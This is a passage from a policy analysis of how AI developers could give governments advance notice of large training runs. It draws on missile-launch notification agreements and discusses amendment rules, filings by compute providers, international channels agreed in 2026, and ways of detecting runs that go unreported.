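Missile agreements often require notice only a day or a few days before a launch, which leaves less time for plans to change. Even the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required only ten days' notice of tests of missile interceptors, according to Alberque and colleagues. Anyone sending a notice 30 days before the example run would have to forecast an end date 102 days away, so the notice would probably need more corrections.

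The missile agreements still provide most of what a rule on changes would need. The right-hand column below is an illustration that no government or researcher is known to have proposed.

| Term | In missile agreements | Illustrative rule for training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Notice holds for 4 days (1988) or 14 days (Russia-China) | The run may start up to 14 days late |
| End | Not given | The expected end may move by 14 days either way |
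| Size | Sender chooses how large an impact area to give | The total may differ from the notice by 30% |
| Extension | At one hour's notice (memorandum of 2000) | A message before the start window closes adds 14 days, at most twice |
| Several events | One notice may cover several launches | One notice may cover all listed stages and versions of one model |
| Amendment | New notice | Within 3 days, if the developer expects to pass a limit, changes site or has stopped for more than 14 days |
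| Closing report | Within 48 hours of launch (memorandum of 2000, Russia-China) | Within 14 days of the end or cancellation, with true dates, total, sites and long stops |

The closing report has a longer deadline because the developer needs time to add up the computation. The 30% margin is the accuracy the EU already asks for.

The 14-day start window and two extensions would allow a total of 42 days, just enough to cover Anthropic's postponement if it lasts the minimum six weeks. If the company postponed the run again in January, it would need a new notice. That seems reasonable, since the chips and security arrangements might by then differ from those in the first notice.

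### Three changes to the example run

The sample notice listed a start date of 1 March 2027, an end date of 12 May and total compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares the illustrative rule with a strict rule that requires an amendment for any change.

| Change | New end date | Strict rule | Tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of peak falls from 40% to 30% | 5 June | A message each time the forecast moves | One amendment |
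| Developer adds 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning | 24 June | One message, and more if the dates move again | One amendment |
| Run stops after day 20 and resumes on another cluster on 1 May | 22 June | Messages for the stop, each new restart date, the new site and the restart | Probably two amendments |

If the chips achieve only 30% of their peak speed throughout, the run takes 96 days instead of 72 and ends 24 days late, with the same total computation. In practice the percentage would probably drift, and engineers would revise their forecast as they went. If the forecast slipped one day at a time, the strict rule would require 24 messages. Under the tolerant rule, the developer would send nothing while it expected to finish by 26 May, which it could do if the chips averaged at least about 34% of peak speed. Testers who had booked staff for 12 May might wait up to two weeks without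 an official explanation, though they could ask the developer.

Adding reinforcement learning changes both the size and the end date:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁹) = 3.75 million seconds ≈ 43 days

The new total of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 60% above the one in the notice. Training would also end a day after the original earliest release date. The extra stage could easily take longer than 43 days, since reinforcement learning often uses the chips less efficiently. Safety monitoring could slow it further. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the model use it checks. If monitoring added that much computation to the whole stage and ran on the same chips, the stage would take about 52 days instead of 43.

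If the original notice had listed this stage, the developer would not have needed an amendment. It might also avoid one if the notice gave only a wide compute band to protect the developer's secrets. A total of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP still lies between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, so only the new end date would require an amendment. If the notice had no end date either, as in the minimal sample, other governments would not learn of the change until the closing report.

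In the third case, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first 20 days, or 28% of the total. If the run resumes on 1 May on an equally powerful cluster, the remaining work takes another 52 days. On a cluster half as powerful, it would take about 105 days, and the run would end on 13 August. The developer would send one amendment once the stop had lasted more than 14 days, and probably another when it knew the new site and dates. If both amendments carried the original notice's number, the agency would not mistake the second part for a new run.

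OpenAI's September pause would not have needed an amendment under this rule, because it lasted only 11 days. The breach that led to it would still have called for an incident alert.

The missile rules are a poor guide in the third case. Under the 1988 agreement a state can cancel a launch without telling anyone, but a developer that abandons the example run after day 20 still has a partly trained model that has passed both common thresholds. The developer could resume training later, or someone could steal the saved copy. A developer that cancels after training has begun should therefore have to file a closing report stating whether it has kept a copy.

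### Too many messages, or one that covers everything

Meta's experience suggests that a strict rule, requiring a message for every interruption, could produce far too many messages. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 200,000 chips would have more than 100 a day, or about 7,600 in 72 days. Newer equipment may fail less often, but even a tenth of that number would be far too many. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies nearly 60 large models a year, so at the full rate the agency would receive about 450,000 messages, almost all about faults that software had already fixed.

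Even if a strict rule exempted technical faults, it could still require a message whenever the expected end date moved. If that happened once a week, each run would produce about ten amendments, and 60 runs would produce about 600 a year. Under the tolerant rule, each run would produce a notice, two amendments and a closing report, for a total of 240 messages a year. A small office could probably read all the messages under either rule. The greater danger of the strict rule is that staff would get used to trivial messages and miss one reporting a much larger run.

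A loose rule, by contrast, would allow notices too vague to be useful. Each January, a developer could announce "one or more runs above 10²⁶ FLOP this year" and would almost always be right. Nobody could prepare testers from such a notice or use it to explain activity at a particular data center. A developer could also make a notice this vague gradually, by extending its start window every two weeks and listing every stage it might add.

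The illustrative rule limits this by allowing only two extensions and one model per notice. A developer could still send ten notices to keep its options open and carry out only one run. But it would have to file closing reports for the other nine, and the agency would soon give its plans less weight.

### Honest mistakes and penalties

A forecast, such as Elon Musk's date for Grok 3, can be wrong without anyone having lied. If governments punished wrong forecasts, developers would protect themselves by giving late dates and wide ranges, and notices would become less useful.

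A better rule would penalise a developer that knew its plan had changed and failed to report it. A government would have to prove what the developer knew and when, which is also the weakness of the EU's two-week rule. The standard for the closing report should be stricter, because by then the developer has the facts.

A developer's chip reservations could provide some evidence of whether it planned a larger run from the start. Suppose it announces a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 200,000 chips, which would take only 16 days, and then raises the total to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the second week. If it had reserved the whole cluster for three months, it would have trouble claiming that the larger run was a late decision.

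An international agency probably couldn't fine companies itself, but its members could discuss repeated errors. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea provides for an annual meeting to review how the agreement and its notifications are working, according to Alberque and colleagues. At a similar meeting on training runs, governments could also widen limits that honest developers kept exceeding.

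### Would the duty delay a start or discourage a stop?

A 30-day notice would rarely delay a very large run, because developers plan such runs further ahead than that. It could delay one that a company wanted to start sooner. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 200,000 idle chips would cost $9.6 million a day, or $288 million over 30 days, though the company would presumably find other work for most of them. The rule could allow late notice with an explanation, much as the 1975 European agreement on manoeuvres did.

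A deadline could also make a developer start too early. If missing the start window meant waiting another 30 days, managers would have a reason to begin the run before staff had finished improving security. Short extensions would remove most of that pressure. The memorandum of 2000, which never came into operation, included them for launches delayed by weather. A developer that expected a longer delay could send a new notice before the old one ran out.

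Stopping a run is already expensive. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, NDTV reports, that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Writing an amendment is trivial by comparison. A company might worry more that the amendment would reveal a safety problem to governments and, if it leaked, to competitors and investors.

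The evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring. Both companies disclosed pauses or delays without a notice rule, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines. The blog adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved. The companies also chose when to speak and what to reveal, and a rule with a three-day deadline would partly remove that choice. This evidence also leaves out any company that stopped a run and told nobody.

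Staff should therefore be free to stop a run first and report it afterwards, without giving a reason in the amendment. The drawback is that outsiders will guess at the reason. Some people in the industry attributed the summer's pauses to a letter that both companies had endorsed, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI linked its pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs of Astra's hacking ability. If something dangerous had happened, the developer would have to explain it in an incident alert anyway.

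The rules for resuming a paused run matter most. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough, and a record of stops and restarts would help outsiders judge whether it keeps that promise. But if every restart required a new 30-day notice, a two-week safety pause in the example run would last at least a month. Managers who were unsure whether a warning sign was serious would then have a strong reason to keep training.

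## Who would send and receive the notices, and how would an unreported run be found?

The developer would have to send the notice, because before training starts nobody else knows for certain what the chips will do. The compute provider could also report the run, so that officials could compare the two reports. The notice would go first to the developer's own government, which could pass it to another state or to an international agency. The arrangements that governments agreed in 2026 cover incidents but not planned training. If a developer sent no notice, outsiders might take weeks to find the run or never find it, because no instrument detects training as reliably as satellites detect a missile launch.

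### Developer or compute provider?

Suppose Company A rents the 200,000 chips for the example run from Company B, from 1 March to 31 May 2027. In January, Company B already knows the number and type of chips, the dates and who is paying. It can also calculate roughly how large a run could be if Company A used every chip for all 92 days at 40% of peak speed:

8 × 10¹⁹ × 92 × 86,400 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

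But Company A could also use the chips to answer customers' questions or run hundreds of small experiments, and the contract need not specify which. If a rule required providers to report every reservation of this size, officials would receive many reports unrelated to training. If it covered only training, the provider would have to rely on its customer to say what the chips were for, a problem that the proposed American cloud-provider rule never solved.

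The provider may recognise a large training run from the traffic between chips, which exchange data almost constantly during such a run. It doesn't have to read the customer's data to do this, but the traffic appears only after the run begins, so it can't replace the developer's advance notice.

Asking the provider about the purpose could also reveal a developer's plans to a competitor, as would happen if the law made SpaceXAI find out what Anthropic planned to train on Colossus 1. A safer rule would have the developer tell the government the purpose directly and the provider report only the chips and dates.

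When a developer uses its own data center, as Meta does at Prometheus, there is no outside provider to confirm what it reports. The government would have to ask the power company or the chip seller, which know much less. If a developer rents from several providers at once, each would see only part of the run.

### Matching two filings

A reference number would be the simplest way to match the developer's notice with the provider's report. The government would issue the number when the developer filed its notice, the developer would give it to the provider, and the provider would include it in its report. Without a number, officials could compare the sites, dates and chips.

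After the example run, Company B would report about 346 million chip-hours. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieved 30–50% of it, the total would be between 3.7 and 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Company A's declared figure of 5 × 10²⁶ falls within that range. If Company A had instead declared 1.5 × 10²⁶, that would imply the chips averaged only 12% of their peak speed, and officials would have reason to ask what else the chips had been used for.

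| What officials receive | Possible explanations | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Two filings that agree | An honest report, or two companies hiding the same thing | Usually nothing |
| Developer's notice only | The developer owns the chips, or the provider is abroad or late | Who owns the chips? |
| Provider's report only | The customer isn't training a large model, or has hidden a run | What are the chips for? |
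| Two filings, but far more chip-hours than the run needs | Other work on the same chips, or an understated run | What used the rest? |
| Neither | No run, or one that both companies have hidden | Other evidence is needed |

Before training starts, officials have only the developer's plan and the provider's reservation to compare. These can show that the chips exist and are available on the right dates, but the chip-hours used can't be counted until later. The comparison is also less reliable if the provider fears losing a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule would therefore need penalties for both companies, so that neither could safely leave the reporting to the other.

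### From the company to a foreign government

On 30 January 2027, 30 days before the example run, Company A would send the full notice to an office of its home government. Staff there would check that the figures agreed with one another and with Company B's reservation. They would then prepare a shorter version that left out the site, the data and the security measures.

The home government would send this version to the international agency, perhaps on the first day of training. The agency would record it and pass it to a contact point in each member state. In a bilateral arrangement, the home government would send it directly to the other government.

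The contact point would still have to forward the notice to the people who needed it. Norway's warning in 1995 failed at this step and never reached the Russian radar crews. Similarly, a notice that stayed in a foreign ministry's inbox would not help an intelligence analyst studying satellite images of the data center.

Amendments would take the same route, with a delay at each step. If the developer had three days to report a change, and the home government, the agency and the contact point each took another three, foreign testers would hear about it after 12 days. That delay would be tolerable in a 72-day run, but a 19-day run might be over by then.

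The route is less obvious when the developer and the chips are in different countries. If an American company trained a model in Norway, the company would send its notice to Washington and the provider would send its report to Oslo. Each government could forward the document it received to the agency, which would then have accounts from two states. These would be harder to falsify than an account from one.

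Such cases may become rarer for American developers. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His remarks did not settle whether they could rent chips in foreign data centers.

### A bilateral line or a shared contact point?

Governments could exchange notices through a direct line between two capitals, like the one between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, or through a shared contact point, like the one Austria runs for the Hague Code.

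Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that before setting up a direct line for AI incidents, the US and China would each have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the notices.

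The same conditions apply to notices of training runs, and the first is the hardest to meet. Neither the United States nor China has a general rule that requires companies to report a run before it starts. If a line opened tomorrow, the American office would have no training notices to send unless companies volunteered them.

A shared contact point needs a host, a secure platform, a standard form and a rule on who may read what. When many countries take part, it requires much less diplomacy than setting up a direct line between every pair. Twenty countries would need 190 direct lines, but only 20 connections to a shared contact point.

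With a shared contact point, a leak in any member state could reveal the training plans of companies in all the others. Triolo told VOA that even a line between two countries would last only if they protected sensitive information well. That gets harder as more people read the notices. A shared contact point is also of limited use until the countries with the largest runs join, whereas a line between Washington and Beijing would cover many of those runs from its first day.

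Countries can send notices both directly to another government and to a larger group. The United States has long sent launch notices directly to Russia while also belonging to the Hague Code. A developer's government could use the same form for both and give the larger group less detail.

### What the institutions of 2026 cover

After Xi Jinping's visit in September, Washington and Beijing announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel. This is the most promising bilateral route for notices. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Neither mentions planned training.

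Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcements left open which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA expected notices about events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computer systems or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also included accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. This could cover a training run that had gone wrong, but the notice would come after the trouble had begun.

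By mid-November the channel was still under development. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in remarks the Treasury released on 11 November, described prompt notices about serious incidents involving either country's models but gave no start date. He also said the governments planned to exchange best practices for testing models before release. This part of the talks is the closest to training plans, but officials could compare testing methods without telling each other which model was coming next. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

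Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

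Trump separately announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. These could include notices of training runs, but KJZZ reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. Xi called for closer communication to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

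The November meeting therefore continued the discussion but did not create a channel that could carry notices. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Even before Shenzhen, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could produce much more than the September results. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, though he thought dialogue could still build some confidence.

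The Paris call of 9 November has more participants but a similar focus. The leaders of nine countries signed it, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, as did the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), supports sharing information on serious incidents and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm". That might cover a worrying test result halfway through a run, but it is unlikely to cover an ordinary plan to train a model.

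The declaration does apply to training in one respect, because developers promise to have ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use", but they don't promise to tell anyone that training is about to begin. The signatories also agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, so the declaration has no office that could receive a notice. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

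In 2026 more than 20 leaders called for an AI body linked to the United Nations, and scientists added a public letter in October. Such a body could eventually become the shared contact point. But both documents are appeals, and neither requires developers to report planned runs or provides staff to read the reports. VOA reports Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", so the United States is unlikely to join such a body early.

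### How outsiders could find an unreported run

Early-warning satellites and radars reveal an unannounced missile launch almost at once. No comparable system exists for training runs, so officials would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Developers' own chips, and providers outside the rule |
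| Electricity use | That a site is working hard | What the chips are computing |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power supply | The work inside, and many smaller sites |
| Chip inventories | How much computation a country or company could do | Chips that are not on the list, and how owners use the rest |
| Inspections | What the chips have been doing | Sites that inspectors don't know about |
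| Staff reports | Plans and deliberate concealment | Runs whose staff stay silent |

Provider records are the easiest evidence to get because companies already keep them for billing. Officials could ask about any customer whose chip-hours implied a run above the threshold. This works only where the provider has to answer, and American policy may be reducing the number of runs this covers. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers outside the United States. If Chinese developers respond by training on their own chips at home, foreign providers will have no records of those runs.

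**Electricity use** is hard to conceal from the company that supplies it. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so the example cluster would draw about 280 megawatts, about as much as 230,000 American homes. But some sites generate their own power, and a meter can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering questions. Large training runs can make a site's power use swing sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together, but operators often smooth out these swings to protect the grid.

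Electricity use is an even weaker sign of a run near the threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasted 8.6 months would need only about 11,000 H100s, which would draw about 15 megawatts. Many ordinary data centers use that much.

Satellite images show computing capacity better than they show training runs. A very large site takes many months to build, and its cooling equipment and power lines are visible before any chips are running. Analysts can use these images to estimate the largest run the site could support. They may also see heat that shows the site is busy, but serving customers produces heat too.

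**Chip inventories** would help because very few companies make the most advanced chips. If each chip had a serial number and a registered owner, officials would know where to look and could add up each developer's computing power. The list would miss smuggled chips. The US government is investigating a chip industry executive for possible smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

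Domestic production leaves a larger gap. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China built up its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, but less advanced chips still count towards a training run. Only the Chinese government could supply a full list of chips made and used in China.

**Inspections** come closest to answering the question itself. Inspectors could examine a site's records and saved copies of a model, then repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether they got the same result. They would not have to check every chip. If a hidden run used a share *f* of the chips on a complete list, and inspectors chose *n* chips at random, the chance of picking at least one from the hidden run would be:

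1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a run used 10% of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If it used 1%, they would need to check 459. Both are small numbers for a country with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they assume that the list of chips is complete, that inspectors can check any chip selected, and that they recognise the run when they see it. Inspections would also require companies to open their most secret work to foreigners, which is far more than they would have to disclose in a notice.

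Reports from employees may be the best evidence that a company deliberately left a run unreported. A very large run needs engineers, security staff and people who negotiate for chips and power, and any of them may know that the company has not reported it. Governments that signed the Paris declaration promised confidential channels and protection from retaliation for employees who raise concerns about systemic risks. That promise would be more useful if a notice rule listed failure to report a run as a valid concern, but it would do little for employees in a country that treats such a disclosure as espionage.

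These signs are stronger evidence together than separately. If a company had bought 200,000 chips, a site had been running at full power for two months, and the site's owner had neither reported a run nor explained the work, officials would have good reason to ask about it, but they would not have proof. A developer could try to disguise a run as ordinary work, and governments have more ways than companies to keep outsiders from looking.

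### What is a notice worth if checks are weak?

Honest notices make hidden runs easier to find because they account for much of the activity outsiders can see. Suppose a rival has ten large data centers working at full power. If notices account for four and published customer services plausibly account for another four, analysts can concentrate on the remaining two. Without notices, they would have six sites to explain. A false notice could mislead them by describing a secret project as something innocent.

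Weak checks can also deter a company that expects to train many models. If officials have an independent 30% chance of detecting each hidden run, a company that hides four runs has a 76% chance of being caught at least once. It would risk a fine, and perhaps its supply of chips, to hide runs that most developers would eventually announce anyway.

This deterrent is much weaker against a government with one secret project that it considers decisive. The government has a 70% chance of escaping detection, and a fine would not deter it. The run that rivals most want to know about would then go unreported. A rival that assumed no run existed because it had received no notice would be worse off than if it had never received any notices.

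A duty to notify gives officials something definite to enforce. A government that discovered a secret run would only have to show that the run had passed the threshold and that the developer had not reported it. Without the duty, it would have to argue that the model was dangerous, perhaps before anyone had tested it. Failure to report would be much easier to prove against a company at home than against another state, where the evidence might come from satellites or spies and the accuser might prefer to stay silent rather than reveal its source.

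A notice system with weak checks is better suited to helping testers prepare for an announced model than to supporting an agreement to keep all runs below some size. Testers need the notice for that model to be accurate, but they don't need to know about every other run. The agreement would fail if even one important run stayed hidden.

### Countries that stay out

China, North Korea and Iran don't belong to the Hague Code, but other countries can still see their launches. If a country stayed out of a notification system for training runs, satellites could supply only part of the missing information. Developers might also move runs there to avoid reporting them, if the country had enough chips and power.

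Members could learn of some training runs by developers from non-member states through companies inside their own borders. For example, a provider in a member state could report when a customer from a non-member state uses its chips. The European Union applies its notice rule to any developer that plans to offer a large model in the EU, wherever the developer trains it. If the law allowed, the EU could pass a short version of those notices to an international agency, including notices from developers whose home governments had not joined the agreement.

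Companies could also take part voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration although the United States did not, and they could in principle send notices to a shared contact point in the same way. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not among the signatories, so a voluntary system would miss some of the largest American developers. A hostile government could also tell its companies to stop sending notices abroad.

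Members might show notices only to states that send their own, which would give others a reason to join and would limit leaks. A state with no large runs could qualify by reporting the use of its data centers. However, non-members would not be told about announced runs, and a non-member with nuclear weapons or a strong cyber force may be the government whose misunderstanding is most dangerous. Members could still send such a state a brief notice for an unusually large run, much as China told selected countries about its missile test in 2024.
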